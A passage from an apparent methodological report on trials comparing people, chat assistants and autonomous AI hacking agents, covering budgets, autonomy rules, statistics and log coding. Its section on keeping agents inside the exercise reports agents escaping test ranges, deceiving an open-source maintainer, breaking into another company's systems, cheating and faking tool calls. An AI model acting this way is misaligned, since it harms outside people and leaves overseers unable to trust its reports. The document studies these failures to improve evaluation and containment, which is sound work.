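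A chat arm with equal tools gets the same machine, installed software, network access and right to install more. The remaining difference is mostly that the agent acts for the person, while the chat assistant advises them. Researchers should also check whether the chat product can run code on its developer's servers, because a chat assistant that does so is already partly an agent. Even with equal tools, the operators may differ in skill. *PentestAgent* (2024) compared an agent with PentestGPT, both using GPT-3.5, but PentestGPT needed a human operator, who was an inexperienced undergraduate on one set of targets and a more experienced doctoral student on another. Random assignment with enough participants balances such differences between arms.

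Matching budgets requires choosing a unit. Over two passes of XBOW, GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens and GPT-5 used 184 million, yet GPT-5.5 cost $69.53 per pass and GPT-5 cost $27.71. A shared dollar budget would therefore favour GPT-5, while a shared token budget would favour GPT-5.5. Chat participants may use so few tokens that no reasonable cap affects them. The simplest approach is to set a cap that neither arm is likely to reach, record the cost and time of every success, and recalculate the results at lower caps.

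Dhakal and colleagues raised the spending cap from $0.75 per challenge for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5, then recalculated GPT-5.5's score by counting only the successes that cost $0.75 or less. GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 challenges, more than the 81 that GPT-5 solved in two passes combined, so the larger budget doesn't explain all of the improvement. As they point out, the recalculation is an approximation, because an agent that ran under a lower cap from the start might have worked differently.

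With equal approved access for security research, every participant uses an account with the same safeguards. Some developers offer more than one version of a model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with some of its guardrails lifted for defenders. If a developer agreed, researchers could also assign access at random within each arm and measure what the safeguards prevent. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) used refusals as an experimental condition, dividing 599 online participants into groups that saw zero, two or four refusals among 18 answers. Approved access takes more effort than the other remedies, and it removes an obstacle that most attackers would face.

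Models may also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues list model updates, new safety filters and changed settings as threats to intervention fidelity, which is whether participants receive the treatment that the study's design specifies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for Zhang and colleagues' biology study, and the researchers made it available to participants. Only 11 percent of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

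A trial of agents might be less lucky. Suppose the newer model replaces the older one halfway through, and the success rates are those in the two-by-two table. If each arm runs half its sessions before the change and half after, the agent's measured gain is 27.5 points. If three quarters of the directed sessions but only a quarter of the chat sessions happen after the change, the measured gain is about 39 points, and scheduling alone accounts for the extra 11.

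If researchers can't keep the model, scaffold and settings fixed, they can preregister a plan by publishing it before they collect data. The plan should specify which versions count, when a new version replaces the old one, and that participants will be randomised separately within each version. Medical standards cover part of this. SPIRIT-AI asks for a plan for updates before a trial starts, and CONSORT-AI covers the reporting of versions afterwards. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds both inadequate for trials like these, because they assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same.

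### Matched arms or products as attackers find them

Attackers choose whole products without holding the model constant or matching token budgets, and few people outside a laboratory use a chat assistant on a computer already set up with an agent's tools. For a government that wants to know what a new release changes, the relevant comparison is between the products people used before and the product they can use now, including its price, its refusals and the difficulty of installing it. Matching the model, tools or token budget can remove the features that make a product dangerous.

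Booz Allen's test of 18 models illustrates the risk. The firm tested them without supporting software, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with a score of 13, against 80 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The firm says Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when given an attack harness (a scaffold built for hacking), but it gives no score for that run. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The size of the effect needs independent confirmation, though scaffold results from *SWE-Test* point in the same direction.

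*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) made a comparison closer to actual use, running three earlier hacking systems, including PentestGPT and CAI, with the most powerful model each supported. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat all the other systems on almost every milestone. This result helps predict which tool an attacker would have preferred at the time, but it can't show whether the advantage came from Anthropic's model or its agent software.

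That gap in understanding matters to a developer choosing safeguards. In the invented example, the newer model gives chat users a success rate of only 15 percent, but withholding the agent software may not prevent most of the harm, because an attacker could connect the model to an open-source agent such as Codex or OpenCode. A matched comparison that also varied the scaffold would show whether withholding the software reduces the harm. A comparison between finished products also goes out of date with the next release and offers little basis for predicting what that release will do.

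*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the question is about the model, and treating model and scaffold as one system if the question is about the product. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot for questions about the model. In the paper's tests, agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of the same models ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is complete agreement.

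Studies of uplift should usually compare products first, because most decisions about release and defence depend on what people can do with the tools they can get. Researchers can add one matched group to explain the result. One group would use the chat product that attackers have now, a second would use a chat assistant with the agent's model and tools, and a third would direct the agent. In the invented example, if the matched tools made no difference, the three groups would succeed 10, 15 and 60 percent of the time. The agent would add 50 points over the current chat product, 5 from the newer model in chat and 45 from handing over execution. About 25 people per group would be enough to detect the two large gaps, but confirming the 5-point gap would take nearly 700 per group, so researchers in most trials could conclude only that it was small.

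## Running the agent with no operator

Measuring what an operator adds requires a good estimate of what the agent does alone. In the invented example, operators succeeded 60 percent of the time and the agent alone 40 percent. If the researchers had set the agent up badly and it could have reached 55 percent, operators would get credit for 15 percentage points they didn't contribute. Published agent scores are a poor substitute for an autonomous arm, because benchmarks may use different time limits and retry rules from the human arms.

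### What counts as autonomous

No agent works without any human involvement. Someone writes the prompt and chooses the target, and someone may restart a hung process, as Sperisen and colleagues did. A workable rule is to call a run autonomous if, after it starts, no person makes a choice that depends on what the agent has done or found. Everything people decide beforehand is part of the condition, and researchers should publish it. The rule allows a timer that kills every command after five minutes, but not a researcher killing a command that looks hung, even if the effect on the agent is the same.

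Under this rule, software can supply the help that takes no judgment, such as telling an agent to continue, which agents often need. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, OpenAI's Codex declared its work finished in under 20 minutes and another scaffold, CyAgent, did so in just under two hours, while the professionals had up to ten hours. An operator would have typed "keep going". Unless the autonomous arm sends that message automatically, the trial's measure of human skill will include typing it.

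| Event | Permitted response | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the prompt | Researchers adapt the briefing that participants receive and test drafts only on other tasks | The full prompt and the number of drafts |
| A command hangs | Software kills it after a fixed time | The time limit and the number of kills |
| The agent stops with time left | Software sends a fixed message or starts a fresh session | The message and the number of restarts |
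| The agent asks a question | Software replies that nobody is available | The number of questions |
| The model refuses | Software repeats the request a fixed number of times | Refusals and what followed each one |
| The provider's service fails | Software retries, then researchers repeat the run | Success rates with and without the failed runs |
| The agent leaves the permitted targets | A monitor ends the run, which counts as a failure | The number of runs ended and the reasons |
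| The agent pursues a dead end | None | Nothing beyond the usual log |

If a researcher breaks the rule and helps the agent, the fairest remedy is to score the run as it stood just before the help. Moving the run to the directed arm would compromise that arm's random assignment.

An agent can also get too much automatic help. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran agents with no person involved, but his software pushed them on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long in one stage of the attack. The prompt also named suitable tools and the order of the stages. Erdem acknowledges that these measures steer runs towards completion. A novice wouldn't have written that prompt, so comparing Erdem's success rates with those of unaided novices would overstate the agent's advantage. Researchers could ask several people who haven't seen the tasks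 to write prompts, then divide the runs among the prompts so that the results reflect ordinary differences in wording.

### Why runs are not people

Erdem's study is useful mainly because it repeated the same test many times. He ran each of four models 100 times against one practice server with three vulnerable services, and counted a run as a full success when the agent exploited all three. Earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times.

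| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Provider's service failed (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of permitted steps (23) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared itself finished too soon (52) |

Three runs of GPT-4o-mini would all have succeeded about one time in six and all have failed about one time in twelve. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target. Even with 30 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval around a success rate near one half extends about 18 percentage points either way.

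Claude's result also shows why researchers should log service failures separately. An early draft of the study reported that Claude refused 42 percent of the time, but when Erdem checked the logs, all of those runs had received error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. Claude succeeded in three of the 42 affected runs and all 58 unaffected runs, so its success rate was 61 percent with every run included and 100 percent without the affected runs. The outage also made Claude seem to get worse over the night, as it exploited the website in 84 percent of the first 50 runs and 54 percent of the second 50. A trial should spread its autonomous runs over the same weeks as its human sessions, so that outages and software updates affect both.

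A hundred runs of one model are like one person attempting a task a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. They show precisely how much that person's results vary by chance, but little about how anyone else would do. In Erdem's study, Qwen tried a password it found in one service on another in 57 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49. Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem's software kept only the most recent messages for the cloud models, so they may have lost track of the password. Whatever the cause, Claude and Gemini probably wouldn't have reused the password in a hundred more runs either.

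Repeated runs therefore can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Suppose that an agent's average success rate is 40 percent, but the rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. With T tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

0.09 ÷ T + 0.15 ÷ (T × R),

where 0.09 is the variance between tasks (0.3²) and 0.15 is the average variance between runs of one task (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.09).

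| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95 percent interval, in points either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 15 |

Forty runs on forty tasks give a better estimate than a thousand runs on ten. If researchers want to know only about the ten tasks they used, the task term disappears, and extra runs do reduce the number of operators a trial needs. But the results are usually meant to apply beyond those ten practice servers, so the wider interval, which includes the task term, is usually the right one to report.

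The analysis should keep these sources of variation apart. One standard approach models the log-odds of success, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), as a sum:

log-odds = arm + task + (arm × task) + person.

The task term allows for some challenges being harder for everyone. The arm × task term allows the agent to be unusually weak or strong on particular challenges, including because of blind spots that its runs share. The person term applies only to arms with participants, since agent runs have no individual skill that carries over from one attempt to the next. Without the arm × task term, the model would treat a thousand runs as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, and a trivial difference could look significant. With only five tasks, researchers can't estimate that term well and would do better to report each task separately.

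### Best of several attempts

An agent can easily try a task many times, so some studies count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 40 percent chance of success per attempt then solves 1 − 0.6³ = 78 percent of tasks in three attempts and 92 percent in five. If operators succeed 60 percent of the time in one attempt, comparing them with an agent that gets three makes them seem to lower the success rate by 18 points instead of raising it by 20, as they do when both get one attempt.

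Multiple attempts inflate an agent's score less when there are some tasks it never solves. If the same 40 percent average comes from an agent that solves half the tasks 80 percent of the time and the other half never, three attempts raise its score only to about 50 percent. So researchers can't convert between the single-attempt average and the three-attempt score without the results of each attempt on each task.

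An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so counting the best of several attempts is reasonable when retries take little effort and failure has no consequences. But a real target may notice the first attempt, and the attacker also has to work out which attempt succeeded, which flag scoring doesn't account for. Researchers should report the single-attempt rate first and give the arms equal time, so that the agent gets as many retries as fit into a participant's session.

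### Token budgets and the 32-step range

Giving an agent a bigger token budget can change its measured ability as much as switching to a new model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus measured time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long human experts take. In the study, which used 291 tasks and ten security professionals, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

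The cap also limits what the test can show at the top end. AISI reported in May 2026 that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its shorter tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that older models soon stopped improving as their token budgets grew, but models since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

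The extra tokens help more on some tests than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescores finished runs at lower token caps, as Dhakal and colleagues did. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with token use, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, runs that used more tokens didn't reliably score higher.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break ciphers. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, its successes on the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49 tasks. The researchers attribute the gains to more time for building and running attacks, not to new skill at cryptanalysis. They suspect that a little human help in delivering the finished attack could add much more, but they had no operators to test that contribution.

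The operator's contribution therefore depends on the token budget. If the agent alone succeeds 40 percent of the time with a small budget and 55 percent with a large one, while agents with operators stay at 60 percent, the contribution falls from 20 percentage points to 5. A trial should publish full curves of both arms' success rates against tokens spent, because any single budget is somewhat arbitrary.

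AISI runs its 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. At the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By AISI's May post, the most completions by any model was 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 had 3.

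Ten attempts per model are too few to rank these models. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10 and 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10. If two models were equally good and each finished about half the time, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The evidence that agents can now finish the whole range is much stronger, since one genuine completion is enough to establish it.

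In July 2026, AISI tested open-weight models on the same range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI plots averages over ten runs and labels any best attempt as such. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the range, but this figure doesn't come from tests with participants. The scores therefore measure how agents have improved, not how they compare with people.

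### ARTEMIS on a live network

The December 2025 study of ARTEMIS comes closest to a published comparison of people and autonomous agents on a real target. ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervising model directs many sub-agents. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had ten security professionals and several agents look for and report vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each valid report earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

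| Scaffold | Model | Score | Rank among 15 | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 95.2 | 2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 7 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 11 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 14 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 15 | 4 of 5 |

The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS with several models outscored the other nine professionals, and 82 percent of its reports were valid, although eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. Three other scaffolds found nothing, two because their models refused the task and one because it stalled early. With GPT-5 alone, the score ranged from zero to 53.2 depending on the scaffold. The choice of scaffold made little difference on Cybench, where GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent. Practice challenges may therefore be a poor guide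 to how a scaffold performs on a large network.

The study compared the agents and participants fairly in several respects. The agents used the same kind of computer as the participants, and although ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, the researchers scored only its first 10 to match the participants' time.

The paper's headline cost comparison, $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS against $60 for a professional, needs qualifying. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes pay for the researcher who watched each run from start to finish. At $60 an hour, that supervision would have cost more than running the $18 version.

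Each version of ARTEMIS has only one scored run in the ranking, so luck could have moved either several places. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for significance tests. They also designed the scaffold's second version after analysing how one of the strongest participants had worked, so that version may have included some of that person's approach.

The ARTEMIS researchers deliberately left out systems that rely on an operator, so their study had no directed arm and can't measure an operator's contribution. It does suggest where an operator might help. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote console, which ARTEMIS missed because it handles graphical interfaces badly. The professionals gave up on an old server when its page wouldn't open in their browsers, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A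 professional directing ARTEMIS might have found both vulnerabilities.

The researchers also sent the GPT-5 version back to look for four vulnerabilities it had missed, with hints at five levels of detail. It succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and found each vulnerability at least once. They conclude that the agent had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them. But the hints came from people who already knew the answers, and an operator on an unfamiliar network would have to guess where to direct the agent.

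### Keeping the agent inside the exercise

During the ARTEMIS runs, a researcher could stop an agent at any moment, and university staff watched the network. No agent left the permitted targets. In 2026, however, models broke out of other hacking tests. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, lists disclosures of such cases by OpenAI and Anthropic, and then one by AISI.

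AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in late July, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, from general network monitoring. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of that alert.

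AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. A participant given an impossible challenge would probably have asked the researchers whether it was broken, but the agent kept looking for other routes. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary. Some agents also misbehaved with a correct prompt, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

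In this incident, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and neither the 9 in 43 nor any success rate from those runs has a simple confidence interval. Agents may also reach the goal by cheating. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions an earlier AISI finding that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated. Researchers should decide beforehand which routes count, excluding flags obtained through messages or accounts left by another run, and should read the transcripts of successful runs.

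The obvious remedy is to isolate the test machines. Alspach cites Accenture's head of cybersecurity, Harpreet Sidhu, who wants such tests run on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet. Developers can do this with their own models, but most outside researchers reach a model through its provider's online service, so their test machines need at least that one connection. The researchers can block every other connection, in the directed arm too, and rely on offline copies of tools and manuals.

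Someone still needs to watch the agent when the network is blocked. AISI now plans monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it will require evaluators to justify internet access each time. Live monitoring takes staff time for every hour of every run, which will limit how many runs smaller groups can do. Software could watch routine traffic and call a person only for exceptions, but researchers should first test it with planted violations. They also need to decide how to handle false alarms, because a monitor that often stops harmless runs lowers the agent's success rate.

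Ethical approval usually protects people who agree to take part. The ARTEMIS professionals consented and had legal protection under the university's disclosure policy, but the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. A review board should ask which outsiders an agent could reach, who can stop it and how fast, and who will tell those affected. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to inform users and remove what the agent had left behind. For a directed arm, the board also needs to know who is responsible if an agent attacks a real system while a participant is nominally in charge. Novices can't reasonably take on that responsibility, so the researchers should accept it in writing before the first session.

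## Recording and coding what operators do

Software can log every step of an autonomous run because everything the agent does passes through its scaffold. When a person directs the agent, some of the work happens outside the scaffold, such as in another window or in a conversation with a teammate. Researchers who keep only the results cannot tell whether an operator rescued a failing run or approved every request without reading it.

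### What to log

A full record covers the operator's prompts, the agent's actions, approval requests and the answers, file edits, commands the operator types by hand, pauses, and outside help. Researchers can store each as one event with the same fields.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session and participant codes | S014, P037 | Link events without naming the person |
| Number and time | 52, at 31 minutes 7 seconds | Give the order of events and the length of pauses |
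| Actor | Operator | Separates the operator from the agent, the scaffold and staff |
| Type | Rejection | Allows counting |
| Content | The exact message, command or edit | Lets coders judge it later |
| Reply to | Event 51 | Connects an answer to its request |
| Shown to the operator | The request, with the evidence open for 12 seconds | Shows what the operator could have known |
| Source of the decision | A person, a standing permission or a software rule | Separates human decisions from automatic ones |
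| Versions | Model requested, model that ran, scaffold | Reveal changes during the trial |

Some commercial agents already record much of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide to Claude Code's logging, the agent can export each prompt, each command's result and each decision to accept or reject a command. By default the export includes the length of each prompt but omits the text of prompts, replies and commands, so researchers who want the text must switch it on beforehand.

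Claude Code logs a result only for commands that ran, so a log of results alone would make operators appear to accept everything. A log of decisions can also mislead if it counts automatic actions as approvals, because an operator who granted one standing permission could appear to have approved fifty commands. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for another of the company's products, separates actions the user approved, actions the user rejected, and actions that started automatically under existing permissions.

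Anthropic's service sometimes retries a refused request on a different model, and the operator never sees the refusal. Counting every refusal would then overstate how often refusals hindered operators, and the operator would be working with a different model without knowing it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model that ran, but they make both fields optional, and a trial should require them.

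The agent's own transcript may also be unreliable. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, cite a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging built into the agent from recorders that capture traffic between the agent and other software. A trial should use both and store the logs where the agent cannot change them.

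If researchers keep only the chat, they lose the approvals operators gave by clicking, the suggestions operators ignored without replying, the time they spent reading, and anything they did by hand. Researchers may also be unable to tell where a flag came from. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the study of competitions at three levels of autonomy mentioned earlier, identified eight invalid submissions in two years. In one recurring pattern, the early steps looked sound, but the final script printed the flag instead of working it out. In another, a supposedly autonomous run included a prompt in which a person named the weakness to exploit.

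### Turning logs into codes

Coding means labeling parts of a log from a fixed list so that researchers can count how often each label occurs. Each labeled part can be a turn (one message or action), an episode (all the work on one subtask) or a session (one person's whole attempt). A codebook defines each label, gives examples and explains how to label borderline cases. HAS-Bench's clarification, feedback and control channels could serve as the first few labels.

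Researchers usually develop the codebook on a few logs and then freeze it before the main coding. If they kept revising it, they would code later logs by different rules from earlier ones, and they might gradually change the definitions in ways that favour the results they hoped to find.

In this invented session, a novice directs an agent under the steering protocol.

| Event | Minute | Actor | What happened | Code |
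|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Operator | Pastes in the briefing and asks the agent to solve the challenge | Full delegation |
| 2 | 5 | Agent | Asks permission to test a suspected weakness | Request |
| 3 | 5 | Operator | Approves within four seconds without opening the evidence | Unchecked approval |
| 4 | 6 | Agent | Repeats the same failed test for 25 minutes | Dead end |
| 5 | 31 | Operator | Reads the log for three minutes | Monitoring |
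| 6 | 34 | Operator | Tells the agent to examine another part of the target | Redirection |
| 7 | 41 | Staff | Restart a practice machine that crashed | Outside help |
| 8 | 46 | Operator | Opens a file that the agent could not read and pastes in its contents | Takeover |
| 9 | 55 | Agent | Submits a flag, which the scoring system rejects | False claim |
| 10 | 56 | Operator | Asks the agent to check its work | Request to check |
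| 11 | 62 | Agent | Submits the correct flag | Success |

Events 3, 6, 8 and 10 are interventions because each changed what the agent did next. The chat alone would show only three of them, since the approval was a click. It would also omit the help from staff and the operator's three minutes of reading, which probably led to the redirection.

An operator's success rate can depend on whether researchers count episodes or sessions. The session contains two episodes, a failure that ends at minute 34 and a success that ends at minute 62, so this operator's success rate is 50% by episode and 100% by session. Researchers should therefore choose the unit of analysis for each outcome before they see the data.

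A second person should code at least a sample of the logs independently. Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders when a label is rare. Suppose that two coders look for rejected commands in 100 turns. Both mark the same 2 turns, each marks 3 that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 92 contain no rejection. They agree on 94 percent of turns, but each marked only 5 percent, so they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

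κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also handles more than two coders and missing labels. *Why are many businesses instilling a DevOps culture into their organization?* (2020), a study of software companies, treats an alpha of 0.80 or more as evidence of reliable coding. Both statistics are fragile when labels are rare. If one coder in the example changed one label to match the other's, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that with only 100 texts, a single changed label can shift alpha dramatically. Researchers should report agreement for each important code, along with how often that code occurs.

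Coders should not know which arm a log came from or what the researchers expect to find. They cannot be fully blinded when participants in one arm chat with a model and those in the other direct an agent, because the logs look different. Researchers can still hide the participant's skill scores, the protocol within the directed arm and, for some codes, the outcome. A coder who knows that a session failed may judge its prompts more harshly.

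Hiding the outcome from coders conflicts with the method in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of coding agents. Its coders read the end of each session first to spot actions whose harmful effects appeared only later. They then group each message with everything the agent does before the next one, and label the person's response to that block as "continued", "corrected", "reverted" and so on. This is a good way to find consequential mistakes. For a trial, coders could first judge the quality of prompts and approvals without seeing the ending, then read the whole session to label what those decisions led to.

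### The William and Mary and IBM study

Tang and colleagues, at William & Mary and IBM Research, coded chat logs from their live 24-hour competition, which had 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and were paid $10 each. They could use CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built, which offered three Claude models and stored every message. The researchers collected 2,299 messages in 168 chat logs from 38 of these players. Players typically ran commands on their own machines, so the logs contain what they pasted back, but not what they tried without telling the assistant or what they discussed with teammates.

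One trained coder did all the main coding. The coder began with labels from the study's surveys and from existing lists of AI errors and prompting techniques, then read randomly chosen logs until 50 consecutive player turns produced no new codes. After refining the definitions on 40 logs, the coder froze the codebook and coded the whole collection, labelling prompts and replies turn by turn and broader patterns by episode. The work took more than 170 hours and produced 9,312 labels from 72 codes.

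After 21 days, the same coder recoded 50 randomly chosen logs without seeing the earlier labels. For the codes used in the findings, positive agreement was 0.74. This statistic is twice the number of labels the two passes share, divided by the total number in both. About a quarter of the labels therefore had no match in the other pass.

The figure measures how consistent one person was, not whether anyone else would apply the codes the same way. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) calls these qualities stability and reproducibility, and treats both as necessary but not sufficient for a valid analysis. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not correctness and that a single coder may have idiosyncratic habits. One coder can miss problems like the one in their published codebook, which gives identical definitions for near misses that the player noticed and near misses that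 the player overlooked. The original coder presumably knew the difference and could have labelled both consistently, but a second coder would probably have asked about it. The code system on the project's website may be clearer, and these two codes account for only nine labels.

Before the competition, 80 percent of players expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, delegation was the most common pattern, at 38 percent prevalence, while refining solutions together, seeking confirmation and rejecting suggestions averaged 16 percent. Players handed over the whole challenge in 210 of the 398 coded delegations. Lower-scoring teams delegated larger tasks as the event went on. Higher-scoring teams often handed over whole challenges at the start, then broke the harder ones into smaller tasks. Each player's total delegations would not show this difference.

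Results varied with players' experience of using AI on security challenges.

| Measure | More AI experience | Less AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of established prompting techniques | 66% | 23% |
| Success rate in episodes with a known outcome | 62% | 27% |
| Prevalence of AI errors | 17% | 42% |

These differences are large, but the success rates leave out episodes whose outcome the coder could not determine. The codebook lists 212 successes, 230 failures and 221 episodes, a third of the total, that ended without a visible result. A player who took the assistant's answer and submitted the flag without sending another message might be in the last group. Event logs from the scoring system could have shown the outcome of many of these episodes.

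Tang and colleagues also found that low-scoring players often sent the same challenge back to the assistant, apparently hoping for a better answer. They report that this "answer shopping" succeeded 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices overall. However, their appendix defines the 13 percent as the share of these attempts that failed. Under that definition, the figure does not support their conclusion that the habit brought no advantage.

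The 23-second median delay described earlier suggests that players checked little, but it covers only commands that players ran and reported, and an experienced player can recognise a harmless command at a glance. The claim that players rejected fewer than 1 percent of commands depends on how one counts. The codebook lists 23 rejections, which is 1 percent of all 2,299 messages but about 4 percent of the 520 labels that mark a command or piece of code the assistant offered. The paper generally reports the median player's rate, which would be zero if most players never openly rejected anything. Rejection was rare by any of these measures, but the logs don't record how many suggestions players ignored without comment.

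### Whether the players were the bottleneck

An autonomous, proprietary security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second in the competition. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600. Tang and colleagues tested each of four scaffolds with three models, and the number of challenges solved, out of 17, varied widely.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
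|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The scaffold mattered much more with the strongest model than with the weakest. Tang and colleagues think the top two scaffolds did well partly because they planned further ahead and let the agent install and run ordinary tools. The other two restricted the agent to special commands or a fixed set of tools.

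The claim that people were the bottleneck has some support. Players and agents used models from the same family on the same unpublished challenges, and players with more AI experience did better. But players had to work through CTFriend's chat window, whereas the agents ran their own commands. The choice of scaffold alone made a large difference even when no people were involved, so CTFriend could have held players back however well they wrote their prompts. The study didn't randomly assign players to CTFriend or to an agent, so it can't separate the two explanations.

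Allowing extra attempts and choosing the best combination also favoured the agents, probably by a lot. Half of the 12 combinations solved three challenges or fewer, and for Claude Code the researchers tried six versions of the prompt and reported the best. If each attempt at a challenge had the same chance of success, an agent that solved 12 challenges in three attempts would solve between about 6 and 12 in one attempt. Players could retry too, but each team had to divide its 24 hours among all the challenges.

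The best agent's four hours of running time leave out the challenges it failed. Judging by the paper's averages, all 17 challenges took about 15 hours, and the reported cost of about $95 covers all of them. Someone who didn't know in advance which challenges the agent could solve would also have had to run it on the ones it failed.

The paper also overstates how much people and agents differed by type of challenge. It puts agents 10.47 percentage points behind people at reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program behaves), but that figure is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. The average gap is 3.5 points. The agents' reported leads in the other categories are also sums. In forensics, the 44.76-point lead is the total across four challenges, an average of about 11 points each.

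Human direction seems to have helped on at least one challenge, a difficult firmware problem. The challenge author compared the logs and found that one team, which asked pointed questions, solved the whole first part and got much further than any autonomous agent. When players only pasted in the challenge, the assistant did no better than the agents. This fits the view that poor prompts wasted the assistant's ability, but it also shows that good operators can contribute something the agents lacked.

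Researchers could easily test the claim by replacing players with a script that runs every command CTFriend suggests and pastes back the output. If the script outscored typical players, that would be good evidence that people were not using all of the assistant's ability. If it did no better, the assistant or its interface would more likely be the limit. A stronger test would be to randomly assign new players to use either CTFriend or an agent with the same model.

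### Using a model to code long logs

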